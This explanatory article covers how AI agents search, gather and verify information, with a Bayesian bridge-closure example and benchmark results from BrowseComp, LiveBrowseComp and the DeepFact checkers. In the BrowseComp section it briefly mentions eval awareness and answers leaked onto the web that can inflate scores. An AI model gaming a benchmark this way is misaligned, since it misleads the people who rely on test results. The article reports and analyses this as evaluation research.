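# How far AI agents can gather and verify information for themselves

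## Why an agent has more to go on than a chat system

A large language model is a computer program that learns from an enormous body of text to continue a piece of writing, which lets it answer questions, write code and hold a conversation. Developers build both chat systems and agents around such models. A chat system answers from the model's training and the conversation, and cannot look anything up or act. An agent chooses an action and uses the result to choose the next one. It may search the web, run a program, query a database or make a phone call. Commercial assistants now do both, often within one conversation, so the distinction is more about how a system handles a particular question than which product it is.

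An agent and a chat system differ when a user makes a factual claim. Suppose a user writes that the bridge on their way to work is closed and asks for another route. Whether the advice is useful depends on whether the claim is accurate.

### What a chat system can do with a statement

A chat system has the conversation and its stored knowledge, which is whatever the model can produce from its weights alone (the numbers that training adjusts). Research papers also call this parametric or intrinsic knowledge. Stored knowledge about the bridge might include its age, the nearest alternative crossing and a repair programme the city announced some years ago. This knowledge ends where the training text ends, usually months before the conversation starts.

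A chat system told that a bridge is closed can check whether the claim is consistent with the rest of the conversation and with what it already knows. If the user mentioned driving over the bridge ten minutes ago, or if the city demolished it in the 1990s, something is wrong. The system can also consider whether the claim is plausible. Bridges do close for repairs, floods and accidents, and a person who wants a detour has little reason to lie. The system can ask who reported the closure and when, and a muddled answer is a reason for doubt. But every answer comes from the same person, who may have read an old notice or confused two bridges. A user can paste in a photograph or a news report, which helps a good deal, but the system still depends on the user to gather that evidence.

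None of this catches an honest mistake that is consistent and plausible. A chat system can't tell from its training text or the conversation whether the bridge is open this morning, so its best reply is to suggest the next crossing upstream if the bridge is closed, and to recommend checking with the road authority before leaving.

### How often models guess

Models that rely on stored knowledge also often give an answer when they have nothing reliable to base it on. Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, measures this with a closed-book test, in which the model has no tools. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original set of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Each question has a short, exact answer that only an expert would be likely to know. The prompt tells the model that it should answer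 only if it is confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong. A second model grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

The firm calls its measure of guessing the "hallucination rate". The definition in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is:

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The rate counts only the questions a model didn't answer correctly. It is the share of those questions on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of giving a partial one or admitting it didn't know. It is easy to misread as the share of all answers that are wrong, which is much smaller.

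Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (17 November 2026) reported that the rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's previous model, GPT-6 Astra, also at maximum effort. The rate was 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

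Argon answered 48% of the questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 4% of the rest, which is about 2 wrong answers per hundred questions. Opus 5.5 gave wrong answers to 50% of the questions it didn't get right, and its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, was 48. That works out to roughly 65 right and 17 wrong per hundred. Opus 5.5 therefore has more facts in its weights than Argon, but it also gives about eight times as many false answers.

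Hallucination rates from different years are hard to compare because the question set has changed. GPT-5 at high effort had a rate of 81% in the 2025 paper, but Artificial Analysis has since removed saturated and publicly available questions, repaired faulty ones and added new ones, and the set now has 3,000 questions (*Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, 2026). Comparing GPT-6 Astra with its successor is fairer, and the newer model did worse, with a rate of 59% against 50%. Other measures are also called hallucination rates. OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a rate of 4.2% and, by that evening, 2%, as Fortune (2026) reported from archived copies of the page. The gap between 2% and 50% for the same model is almost certainly due to different measures.

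An agent that recognises it doesn't know something can look it up, whereas a chat system can only say that it doesn't know. This makes a low guessing rate more useful in an agent. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a small model such as Claude 4.5 Haiku, which answered only 16% of the questions correctly but had a guessing rate of 26%, may suit work with tools for this reason. They also argue that a model needs stored knowledge to use tools well, since one that does not recognise an acronym will search for the wrong thing.

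### The agent loop and its channels

An agent works in a loop. The model reads its context, which is all the text (and perhaps images) it has received and produced so far. It writes out its reasoning, called a thought, and then chooses an action. The action is usually a tool call, a single request to something outside the model. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result, called an observation, to the context. The model then repeats these steps with the longer context until it gives a final answer or reaches a limit on the number of steps.

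*Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026) writes the probability that the model chooses action a at time t as π(a | c), where c is the context at that moment. Thoughts and observations both lengthen c, but a thought adds only the model's own words. A chat system that reasons for ten minutes can work out a great deal from the information it has, but it would need an observation to learn the state of a bridge this morning.

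Observations can come through six channels.

- Search covers finding and reading pages and documents. Benchmarks such as BrowseComp test it with facts that are hard to find.
- Computation means running code, for instance to total a spreadsheet or to see whether a program works.
- Records are databases, mailboxes, logs and files that the public web does not carry. One test that Artificial Analysis runs, AutomationBench-AA, places agents among simulated versions of business applications such as Gmail, Slack and Salesforce.
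- People can answer questions and look at things on the agent's behalf. In the benchmark 𝜏²-Bench Telecom, which simulates technical support, the agent and the customer must coordinate their actions to fix a fault.
- Sensors include cameras, traffic counters and the instruments on a robot.
- Experiments differ from the other channels in that the agent changes something and watches what happens. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* mentions a test, the Vals Science Index, in which models run experiments to infer how a simulated system works. Experiments are also central to the "era of experience" thesis, that AI systems will come to learn mainly from the results of their own actions.

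Few agents have all six channels. Whoever deploys the agent decides which ones are open, and can limit it to a few. In AA-Briefcase, a test of office work over long projects, Artificial Analysis allows an agent up to 500 turns per task but no internet access, so it has only the files supplied and whatever it can compute from them.

Language models gained access to outside information gradually. In 2020 Patrick Lewis and colleagues introduced retrieval-augmented generation, in which software fetches passages that match a question and the model writes its answer with those passages in its context. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Research*, describe the model's part in this as passive consumption, because it does no exploring of its own. OpenAI's WebGPT (2021) gave a language model a text-only browser, with commands for searching, following links and quoting. In *ReAct* (2022), Shunyu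 Yao and colleagues had a model alternate between thought, action and observation. With access to Wikipedia, their method beat one that produced actions without reasoning, on multi-step questions and on fact-checking, and the best results came from combining looked-up facts with the model's internal knowledge. The reason for such gains is disputed. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) traced them, in planning tasks such as those of the simulated household AlfWorld, to worked examples in the prompt that closely resembled the task, and found no benefit from interleaving thought with action. That criticism applies to ReAct as a way of planning, and a fetched page can still contain a fact the model's weights lack. By 2025 companies were selling deep research agents, which search and read over many steps and write a report with citations; OpenAI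 released one under that name in February. Zhang and colleagues divide such an agent's work into planning, developing questions, exploring the web and writing the report.

### Gathering and verification

Gathering relevant material does not by itself make a claim better founded. Verifying a claim means obtaining evidence that would probably have come out differently if the claim were false. An agent that searches for the name of the bridge and the word "closed" may well find an article about a closure two years ago. That article would turn up whether or not the bridge is closed today, so it does very little to verify the claim.

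Probability theory makes the distinction exact. The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if the claim is false)

A ratio of 1 means that the evidence is worthless for deciding the question. Ratios above 1 favour the claim and ratios below 1 count against it. Bayes' rule, in its odds form, gives the size of the change:

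new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so odds of 3 to 1 correspond to a probability of 75%. If the old article has a 60% chance of turning up when the bridge is closed and a 50% chance when it is open, finding it multiplies the odds that the bridge is closed by 1.2, so odds of 2 to 1 become 2.4 to 1. Finding ten sites that copied the article would not change the odds any further.

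### The bridge, step by step

The probabilities in this example are invented but reasonable. Suppose a bridge of this type is closed on one day in a hundred. Stored knowledge can supply a background rate like this, which puts the starting odds at 1 to 99. The user's statement that the bridge is closed is strong evidence, because few people say an open bridge is closed. If 20% of users would mention a real closure and 0.1% would report one by mistake, the statement is 200 times as likely when the bridge is closed, and the odds rise to about 2 to 1. A chat system has to stop there, at a probability of about two in three.

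An agent can keep gathering evidence. It checks a traffic feed and finds that no vehicles have crossed in the past half hour, even though it is mid-morning. It then fetches a roadside camera image, which shows barriers across the road. Finally, it calls the road authority, where an official confirms the closure.

| Evidence | Chance if closed | Chance if open | Likelihood ratio | Odds that the bridge is closed | Probability |
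|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background rate | – | – | – | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| User's statement | 20% | 0.1% | 200 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| Traffic feed: no vehicles | 90% | 10% | 9 | 18 to 1 | 95% |
| Camera: barriers | 80% | 4% | 20 | 360 to 1 | 99.7% |
| Road authority: confirms | 90% | 3% | 30 | 11,000 to 1 | 99.99% |

These checks count as verification because each could have had the opposite result. If the camera had shown cars driving across, that image would have been very unlikely with a closed bridge (say 2%, for an old image or the wrong camera) and quite likely with an open bridge and a broken traffic counter (say 70%). The ratio would have been 1 to 35, and the odds would have dropped from 18 to 1 in favour of a closure to about 2 to 1 against.

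The call is also useful in a way the table does not show, because the official may add that the bridge is closed to vehicles until Friday but open to pedestrians. "The bridge is closed" combined several claims, and the one that matters to a user who walks to work, that pedestrians cannot cross, is false.

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the agent judges each new piece of evidence in light of what it already has. The barriers in the camera picture were new evidence, but an empty road would have added little because the traffic feed had already shown that nothing was crossing. Errors that affect several observations at once do more damage. Suppose that, after all three checks, there is still one chance in a hundred that the agent looked up a different bridge with the same name. If it did, the feed, the camera and the official all described the wrong bridge, and the agent has only the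 user's word, which gives odds of 2 to 1 that the bridge is closed. This possibility alone leaves about one chance in three hundred that the user's bridge is open, far more than the one in 11,000 in the table. Further pictures of the wrong bridge will not reduce that chance, but asking the user which town the bridge is in would.

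## How agents search and read the web

The retrieval-augmented systems of 2020 fetched passages once and answered from them. A search agent searches repeatedly, basing each query on what the earlier ones found. *MagTrace* (2026) measured how much the extra searching helps on questions about the magnetic order of materials. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.548 without searching, 0.676 after a single search of the literature and 0.839 as a full agent, so more than half of the improvement came after the first search. Two of the three other Claude models in the experiment did no better with a single search than with none.

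### A search run, step by step

BrowseComp, a benchmark that OpenAI released in April 2025, tests this kind of searching. One of its public sample questions, reproduced on Steel.dev's leaderboard page *BrowseComp*, asks for a fictional character who sometimes speaks directly to the audience, is known for his humour, and got help from selfless ascetics in his backstory. He also had a television show between the 1960s and the 1980s that ran for fewer than 50 episodes. The answer is Plastic Man, a comic-book superhero.

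An agent starts by splitting the question into clues and judging which will narrow the search most. If the question describes a funny character who talks to the audience and owes their start to monks, "superhero origin story monks" is a better first query than "funny character who breaks the fourth wall", because far fewer characters have that origin. The search engine returns titles, addresses and short extracts, and the agent has to decide from those alone which pages to open. The agent that *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested received up to ten results per query and had to state what information it wanted each time it opened a page.

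Software then turns the page into something the model can read. *WEB$HELL* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of doing this, using GPT-5.6 Luna. Many search agents receive cleaned text, which is compact but often lacks the page's buttons and input boxes. Browser agents receive an accessibility tree, the structured outline of a page that browsers also supply to screen readers. It keeps the controls but is long and cluttered. A newer approach saves each page as a file, so the agent can search it for a word and read only the lines around it.

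Each format suits some tasks better than others. Kim and colleagues gave one agent both cleaned text and a browser. On WideSearch, a test of filling in tables from many web pages, it scored 66.0%, about the same as the 65.8% average for agents built for searching, but it used about four times as many input tokens (the word fragments that models process). The agent often read the same page in both formats to check that neither left anything out. The browser was more useful on tasks that involve operating a website, where the combined agent scored 74.0%, compared with an average of 54.7% for agents built for navigation. Adding saved files improved the agent's table-filling and reduced its token use. It also made the agent worse at operating websites, because a line of text that matches a search doesn't show which button to press.

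Some agents condense a page further before the main model sees it. Search-o1, for example, summarises the relevant parts of each document in a separate step. The summary may leave out a detail that only becomes relevant later. An agent that reads about Plastic Man's origin while looking for monks may not keep the date of the television series, and would then have to fetch the page again.

Even condensed pages eventually fill the context, and developers handle this in different ways. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes BrowseComp runs in which the software compacted the context, replacing it with a summary, whenever it reached 200,000 tokens. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic-centred family of models, describes a version of a cruder method called discard-all. It deletes every earlier tool call and result once the context reaches 95,000 tokens, and the model then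 continues the task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a third method, used so far in the company's coding tool Codex. The model keeps running notes and can search its earlier context, because repeated summaries tend to lose details such as why an attempt failed.

How an agent manages its context affects its score a good deal. According to figures Steel.dev collected, GLM-4.7 scored 52.0% on BrowseComp without context management and 67.5% with it. Qwen3.5-397B scored 69.0% with a simple method of folding up old context and 78.6% with discard-all. Surprisingly, throwing everything away worked better than keeping a condensed version, perhaps because a fresh start also gets rid of wrong leads.

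An agent follows a lead by using something it found on one page in its next query. For example, a list of superheroes trained or rescued by monks might include Plastic Man, whose name the agent can then search with "TV series" and "number of episodes". These later searches are verification in the sense defined earlier, because a series with 200 episodes would rule him out. A model that already associates Plastic Man with monks can go straight to these checks.

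Finally, the agent has to decide when to stop. Ideally it stops when one candidate fits every clue and it has looked for other candidates. Its searching is also limited, for example to 100 turns in the BrowseComp-style tests of *Jais 3* and 250 steps in *LiveBrowseComp*. More searching doesn't help when the question is unclear. The Decoder's *AI search agents don't fail at searching* describes DiscoBench, a test from Tencent and Tsinghua University whose 211 tasks contain ambiguities, such as a description that fits two people. At each checkpoint the agent can search further, ask the user or answer. The best of eleven models, Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro, got 43.1% of the tasks right without a hint that a question might be ambiguous. Repeated searching often did worse than guessing.

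### BrowseComp and its scores

BrowseComp has 1,266 questions with short answers. Its writers started with each answer and worked backwards to the question, which makes the answer hard to find but easy to check. For example, identifying a fictional character from a few loose clues can take hours, but someone given the name Plastic Man can check it against the clues in minutes. This makes grading simple, but it limits the benchmark to questions with one stable answer somewhere on the public web. It excludes questions about changing conditions, such as the state of a bridge this morning.

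When OpenAI launched the benchmark, GPT-4o answered 0.6% of the questions correctly without browsing and 1.9% with it. OpenAI's Deep Research agent, which the company had trained on tasks of this kind, scored 51.5%. On Steel.dev's list, GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 54.9%, and GPT-5.5 Pro, from April 2026, scored 90.1%. Progress has been slow since then, partly because there is little room left for improvement. In OpenAI's table, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 90.4%, Claude Opus 5 scored 90.8% and GPT-6 Astra scored 91.5%. Kimi K3, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, scored 91.2% in the October 2026 version of Steel.dev's list.

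The differences between the top scores mean very little. Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol is about 14 questions out of 1,266, and a score near 91% on that many questions has a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points. The software around the model can make a much bigger difference. OpenAI reported 82.7% for GPT-5.4, while *LiveBrowseComp* measured 72.1% for the same model in an agent without context management. The token budget matters too, and Anthropic's chart for Opus 5 runs from one million to ten million tokens per question. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) documents that some answers have leaked onto the web, so a high score may include a few answers that an agent came across there.

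### Dividing a search among several agents

The highest of these scores, 93.6%, came from an experiment in which Anthropic had ten copies of Claude Opus 5 work together on each question. The best single agent in the same experiment scored 90.5%, so the team's error rate was about a third lower (6.4% compared with 9.5%).

Every agent on the team sees the whole question and has the same tools. One agent coordinates the work and submits the answer. The agents message one another, and each message arrives after the recipient's next tool result. On the Plastic Man question, one agent could search comic-book heroes while another searched lists of 1970s cartoons, and either could send a promising name to the others to check.

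Anthropic also tested a more hierarchical design, in which a lead agent creates as many subagents as it wants and gives each one instructions. A subagent never sees the original question. Its context contains only its own assignment, but it may overlook a page that would answer the original question. The design scored 2.8 points above a single agent with a budget of ten million tokens. A third arrangement gives agents fixed jobs. The OWL system, which *HyperBrowseComp* (2026) used in its tests, has a task manager, a coordinator, a researcher and a synthesizer.

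A team of agents can search in parallel, each with its own context. In Anthropic's tests, each agent in a team had a limit of one million tokens, so ten agents could together read as much as a single agent with a limit of ten million, and each had less to compress. Five agents finished 5.6 times as fast as that single agent and ten finished 5.9 times as fast, so the second five added almost no speed. Cost rose with the number of agents. Anthropic calculated these times from token counts and measured tool delays, and used a pre-release configuration of the model, so the comparison between designs is more reliable than the absolute numbers.

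Other models show similar gains from using several agents. R&D World (2026) lists Claude Opus 4.8 at 84.3% working alone and 88.5% with several agents, and Claude Mythos 5 at 88.0% and 93.3%. In Steel.dev's list, Kimi K2.5 went from 74.9% to 78.4%. A gain of three to five points is useful on hard questions, but a single agent already achieves most of the multi-agent score.

### Finding answers or confirming them

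A model that already remembers the answer to a question needs the web only to confirm it. *LiveBrowseComp*, a study from Harbin Institute of Technology and the Chinese company Xiaohongshu, investigated how often agents do this and concluded that they depend heavily on stored knowledge, a problem it calls intrinsic knowledge dependence. The evidence comes from three diagnostic tests on existing benchmarks and from a new benchmark about recent facts.

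The first diagnostic was a closed-book test, in which models answered without searching. MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of BrowseComp questions and DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 20.4%. Search raised MiniMax's score by 28.5 points and DeepSeek's by 49.4. Closed-book scores averaged 38.9% across six models and four benchmarks.

Those percentages are pass@4 scores, which count a question as answered if any one of four attempts is right. This is generous for short answers because a model can make four different guesses. If the attempts were independent, a model that is right only 14% of the time on a single try could reach a pass@4 of 44.5%. Closed-book ability also varies widely between models. In *DeepStress* (2026), which used a subset of the same questions, GPT-5 mini answered 2% without search and GPT-5 nano answered none.

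MiniMax's result is also strange for a model of its size. *LiveBrowseComp* attributes high closed-book scores to broad knowledge of the world, but MiniMax M2.5 is the smallest of the models whose size the paper gives. It has 230 billion weights, against 1.6 trillion for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, yet it recalls twice as many answers, so it may well have seen these questions, or very similar ones, in training. *LiveBrowseComp* is probably right that contamination isn't the whole explanation for high scores, but MiniMax is a poor example of a model that scores well through broad knowledge.

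For the second diagnostic, the researchers used BrowseComp-Plus, which pairs 830 of the BrowseComp questions with a fixed library of 100,195 documents. For each question, labels mark the documents that support the answer and the "hard negatives", which look relevant but don't support it. The researchers deleted all the supporting documents but left the search tool working. Average pass@4 across six models fell from 26.1% closed-book, without search, to 6.2% with search, and every model did worse with search than without it. MiniMax M2.5 dropped the most, from 44.5% to 8.0%. Kimi-K2.6 had the lowest score with search, 2.3%, down from 25.5%.

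*LiveBrowseComp* argues that a robust agent would have kept its plausible first answer when the search turned up nothing useful, but that is too harsh. Suppose an agent suspects Plastic Man and runs twenty searches, none of which finds any connection between him and monks. On the open web, where fans have documented every superhero's origin, this would be good evidence against him, and it would be sensible to give him up. The agents couldn't have known that someone had removed the relevant pages. The test shows that they rely on search to confirm what they remember, and that documents which merely look relevant can draw them away from a correct answer, but it doesn't show that they were wrong to look for confirmation.

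The third diagnostic traced where the agents' queries came from. For every model, more than half of the queries rested on information that had first appeared in the model's own reasoning, and the share rose above 60% later in the search. The researchers also measured how often agents used the evidence when a search returned a supporting document. They counted it as used if it appeared in the model's reasoning or final answer within the next three rounds. The rate was 32.2% for DeepSeek v3.2, 31.5% for Kimi-K2.5, 30.8% for MiniMax M2.5 and 24.7% for GLM-5.1.

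The low rate of use is more worrying than the searching from hunches. Human researchers also start from hunches, which is fine if the results can change them. But a better search engine won't help an agent that ignores the right page when it is already in its context. Some of the unused evidence may have repeated what the agent had already read, so the true rate of neglect could be lower than two in three.

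### What happens when the facts are new

To keep agents from answering from memory, the researchers wrote 335 questions that each depend on at least one fact published in the previous 90 days. They started from public databases of news, films, video games, sports results, earthquakes and software security flaws, and dropped events that had been widely covered. One question leads through a World Health Organization report and a Canadian company with a bird-related name to WorkTime, a program in which someone had found a vulnerability.

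Reviewers checked that each answer was correct and unique. They discarded questions that could be answered from older pages alone, or that any of three people could solve within 30 minutes. Without access to outside sources, every model scored below 2% on the finished set.

The researchers tested eleven models with the same agent software, and averaged four attempts per question instead of taking the best of them.

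| Model | BrowseComp (%) | LiveBrowseComp (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1 | 43.2 | 28.9 |
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3 | 41.5 | 35.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.3 | 41.4 | 27.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0 | 40.0 | 27.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 61.4 | 38.3 | 23.1 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 51.4 | 37.6 | 13.8 |
| GLM-5.1 | 68.0 | 33.9 | 34.1 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 62.4 | 31.7 | 30.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 60.6 | 30.5 | 30.1 |
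| GLM-5.0 | 59.0 | 28.5 | 30.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4 | 28.0 | 32.4 |

The study's abstract gives the drop as 25 to 40 points, but the drops calculated from its results range from 14 to 36 and average about 29. On BrowseComp, the agents answered a cluster of questions within very few turns, as one would expect if they already suspected the answers. That cluster largely disappeared on the new questions.

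To check whether the new questions were harder, the researchers gave both sets to people who had not helped write them. These people could use only web search and had to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up. They solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones, in similar times. This is the study's best evidence that the agents scored lower on the new questions because the facts were recent. Even so, GPT-5.4 scored 43.2% on the new questions, compared with 31% for the human searchers, and most of the other models at least matched the humans.

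It is less certain how much of the drop is due to memory. If remembered answers explained all of it, a model that could recall more of them should have lost more. In the second diagnostic, MiniMax M2.5 scored 44.5% closed-book and Kimi-K2.5 scored 19.7%, yet they lost similar amounts, 32 and 30 points. Stored knowledge probably also helps a model choose which names to search for and which websites to check, even when it can't produce the answer. The sites agents usually search may also have little coverage of recent, obscure events.

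According to the study, rankings on older benchmarks also no longer reliably predict performance. The rank correlation between BrowseComp and LiveBrowseComp was 0.74, compared with 0.87 between BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart. With only eleven models, that difference could be due to chance, and 0.74 is still fairly high. But some models changed rank strikingly. DeepSeek v3.2, for example, was last on BrowseComp, almost 17 points behind GLM-5.1, but ranked sixth on LiveBrowseComp, ahead of GLM-5.1.

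Later models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra appear to have no published LiveBrowseComp scores. On a similar test, *EvoBrowseComp* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 answered 9.0% of the English questions without tools and 46.2% with them. It scores 84.3% on the original BrowseComp, so the gap between old and new facts was still there a few months later, though the tests may differ in difficulty.

Agents can find facts they don't already know. Models that knew almost none of the LiveBrowseComp answers found between 28% and 43% of them by searching, and most people couldn't answer the questions after two hours. But a BrowseComp score of 70% or 90% overstates how often an agent will find a fact from last month that is equally hard to find, usually by around 30 points for the models in the study.

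On everyday questions, which are easier, newer models rely on memory much less than older ones. *AX is the New AEO* (2026) put 90 questions that a buyer might ask about a business to successive OpenAI models, with the option to search. A second model judged how much of each answer came from memory. The share fell from about half for GPT-4.1 to 14% for GPT-5.6. This is compatible with the finding about queries, because an agent can choose where to look from memory and still take the content of its answer from the pages it finds.

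### When the answer isn't on any one page

A BrowseComp task ends once the agent has found and checked the answer, but many real research tasks require the agent to work out the answer from figures in several documents. *DEEPWEB-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 100 tasks. Each task is a table with eight entities, such as Chinese carmakers, and eight questions about each of them, which makes 6,400 cells across the benchmark. Only one of the eight questions asks for a figure that a primary document states outright. Four require a calculation from several figures, two ask for a projection or the result of a hypothetical scenario, and one tests what the agent does when sources conflict or nobody has published the number. The reference answers draw on about 22 different web pages per task.

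A correct value with a correct derivation earns a full point, and partly correct answers earn half or a quarter. If a figure isn't publicly available, the agent gets full marks for saying so with a justification, and no marks for giving a precise number. GPT-5.5 scored highest of the nine models, with 33.4%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 31.8%. Kimi K2.6 scored lowest, with 16.8%. The models averaged 83% on luxury-goods companies but only 15% on mortgage investment trusts, which report their finances in less standard ways.

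Two annotators classified the causes of 500 failures.

| Cause of failure | Top four models | Other five models |
|---|---|---|
| Precise figure where none was justified | 22% | 38% |
| Right inputs, wrong or unfinished calculation | 31% | 24% |
| Picked one source without mentioning a conflict | 18% | 14% |
| Strayed from the scope of the question | 15% | 12% |
| Failed to find an available source | 14% | 12% |

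GPT-5.5 made one of the calculation errors when working out the carmaker BYD's gross profit per vehicle. It found all three figures it needed: car revenue of 602 billion yuan, a gross margin of 20.2% on that revenue, and 4.27 million vehicles delivered. The right answer is about 28,500 yuan, but GPT-5.5 applied the margin to the whole company's revenue of 777 billion yuan, which gives about 36,800, or 29% too much. (Xie and colleagues describe the result as 34% too low, which doesn't fit their own figures.) In another case, a company had never published the requested figure. Qwen 3.6 Plus gave a precise value from an anonymous blog and scored nothing, while Opus 4.7 replied that the figure was not available and got full marks.

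Xie and colleagues conclude that retrieval is not the bottleneck. Their table of failures supports this, but their scores cast some doubt on it. The models averaged 32.8% on questions that only required finding a published figure, not much better than the 26% to 28% on other kinds. If agents had nearly mastered retrieval, they should have scored far higher on the first kind. The time limit may partly explain the low score. An agent had 30 minutes and 200 tool calls to fill 64 cells, or about 28 seconds and three calls per cell, and any cell it left empty scored zero.

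Later models do better on a broader set of tasks, though the scoring is different. *LIFESEARCH* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve agents on 203 research requests from work and everyday life, and marked each report against about 20 specific criteria. GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest, with 63.4%. Some agents used evidence from outside the period the user had asked about, or left out things the user had specifically requested. Others stopped to ask for clarification when they were supposed to complete the run on their own.

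## How agents check claims against sources

A report from a deep research agent can contain hundreds of factual statements, and an expert may need hours to check a single difficult one. Developers have therefore built agents that do the checking, and researchers use similar software to measure how often AI-written answers agree with their sources. Most of these checkers follow a similar procedure.

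### From a paragraph to a verdict

The checker starts by splitting the text into claims, since one sentence can contain several. For example, in spring 2026 one of Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, stated that Artemis II is a crewed mission that orbits the Moon. The mission does have a crew, but the claim about orbiting is false because the flight plan looped around the Moon without entering orbit. A checker that gives one verdict for the whole sentence has to reject the true claim along with the false one.

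Each claim must then make sense by itself, so "it orbits the Moon" becomes "Artemis II orbits the Moon". A medical claim may also need to specify the patients and the alternative treatment, since "the drug reduced deaths" means little without them. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, had two people check the claims that their software extracted from 100 overviews. Only 24 of the 1,379 claims were faulty, but the software had missed another 273 facts, about one in six, which would therefore not be checked against sources.

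Next, the checker looks for evidence, either in the cited pages or on the open web. Searching for the claim's own words isn't enough. A search for "Artemis II orbits the Moon" tends to bring up pages that use the same loose phrase, whereas a search for the mission's flight path will bring up pages that could show the claim is wrong.

Finally, the checker compares the evidence with the exact wording of the claim, including its dates, quantities and qualifications, and gives a verdict. It also needs a way to abstain. *MiroEval* (2026), a benchmark from MiroMind, which develops deep research agents, has its checking agent choose between right, wrong, conflict and unknown. Separating conflict from unknown helps because more searching may settle an unknown claim, while conflicting sources require a judgement about which to trust.

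### DeepFact

In 2024 Jerry Wei and colleagues described SAFE, an early automated checker. It splits an answer into claims, runs several Google searches for each one and judges the claim from the short extracts on the results page. This method suits simple facts such as a date of birth. Claims in research reports are harder to check because the evidence for one sentence may be spread across a whole paper, with no single extract that states it directly.

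*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) introduces a checker for such reports. The checker first reads the whole report, since a sentence like "the second method performed better" can't be understood without its context. It then writes search queries that cover different sides of the claim, fetches documents and summarises them. To recover details that the summaries dropped, it writes detailed questions about each document and goes back to the text for the answers. If the evidence is still too thin and the budget allows, it searches again. Otherwise it gives a verdict and a written rationale.

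The verdict applies to a whole sentence. A sentence is "supported" if sources cover every part of it and no equally credible source contradicts any part. It is "contradictory" if any part is contradicted, and "inconclusive" if no part is contradicted but at least one remains unsettled. When scoring checkers, Huang and colleagues combine the contradictory and inconclusive sentences into a single "unsupported" class, so their accuracy figures don't show how well a checker can tell a false claim from one that nobody has established.

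The test set has 621 claims from 15 reports by deep research agents.

| Checker | Accuracy | Supported claims it accepted | Accepted claims that were supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 55.9% | 40.6% | 76.3% |
| FIRE | 58.5% | 58.3% | 69.2% |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 98.9% | 66.7% |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 83.4% | 88.2% | 85.7% |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 87.2% | 91.9% | 87.9% |

About three in five of the claims are supported, so a checker that accepted every claim would score roughly 60%, higher than SAFE or FIRE. SAFE rejects most supported claims because it finds no extract that matches them. GPT-Researcher, a research agent that Huang and colleagues adapted for checking, accepts nearly every claim, apparently because it treats a page on the right topic as support. DeepFact-Eval seems to avoid this by asking detailed questions, which also make it expensive, at $1.16 per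 claim with GPT-4.1.

### Experts as labellers and as auditors

These accuracy figures are reliable only if the labels are correct. Huang and colleagues recruited PhD students who had published in the relevant fields and gave them reports on questions the students had written. Among the claims, the researchers hid 143 whose correct labels they already knew. They had planted an error in 120 of these, for example by reversing cause and effect or dropping a qualification.

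Working alone, the experts judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Rejecting every claim would have scored 84%, so most of the experts' mistakes must have come from accepting planted errors. This is a poor result for people working in their own specialities, and many benchmarks rely on one or two such experts per item.

The researchers then changed the experts' job to reviewing disagreements. Whenever a checking agent disagreed with the current label, it submitted its verdict and evidence, and the expert compared this with the existing rationale and kept the stronger of the two. The researchers scored the agent only after this review. They ran three of these rounds, with a stronger agent each time, and accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 80.4%, then 85.3%, then 90.9%. The experts weighed the evidence rather than simply deferring to the agent. In the first of these rounds, the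 agent was right and the expert had been wrong on 28% of the hidden claims, and the expert switched to the right answer in four out of five of those cases. Experts switched from a right answer to the agent's wrong one on only 2.8% of the claims.

This evaluation is somewhat circular because DeepFact-Eval proposed the revisions in two of the three rounds, and Huang and colleagues then scored it against the revised labels. Even honest experts may have moved the labels towards the kind of evidence DeepFact-Eval is good at finding. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this risk and plan to limit it with further expert audits.

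Results on other people's data are therefore valuable. DeepFact-Eval agreed with 84.6% of the labels in SciFact, a set of scientific claims, and 82.0% of those in Factcheck-Bench, a set of more general claims. Huang and colleagues raise these figures to 94.7% and 93.0% after re-examining the cases where the checker and the label disagreed. The revised figures are too high, because reviewing only disagreements can only raise the score, since it misses cases where the checker and the label are both wrong. An accuracy between 80% and 90% is more believable.

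### Links to pages that never existed

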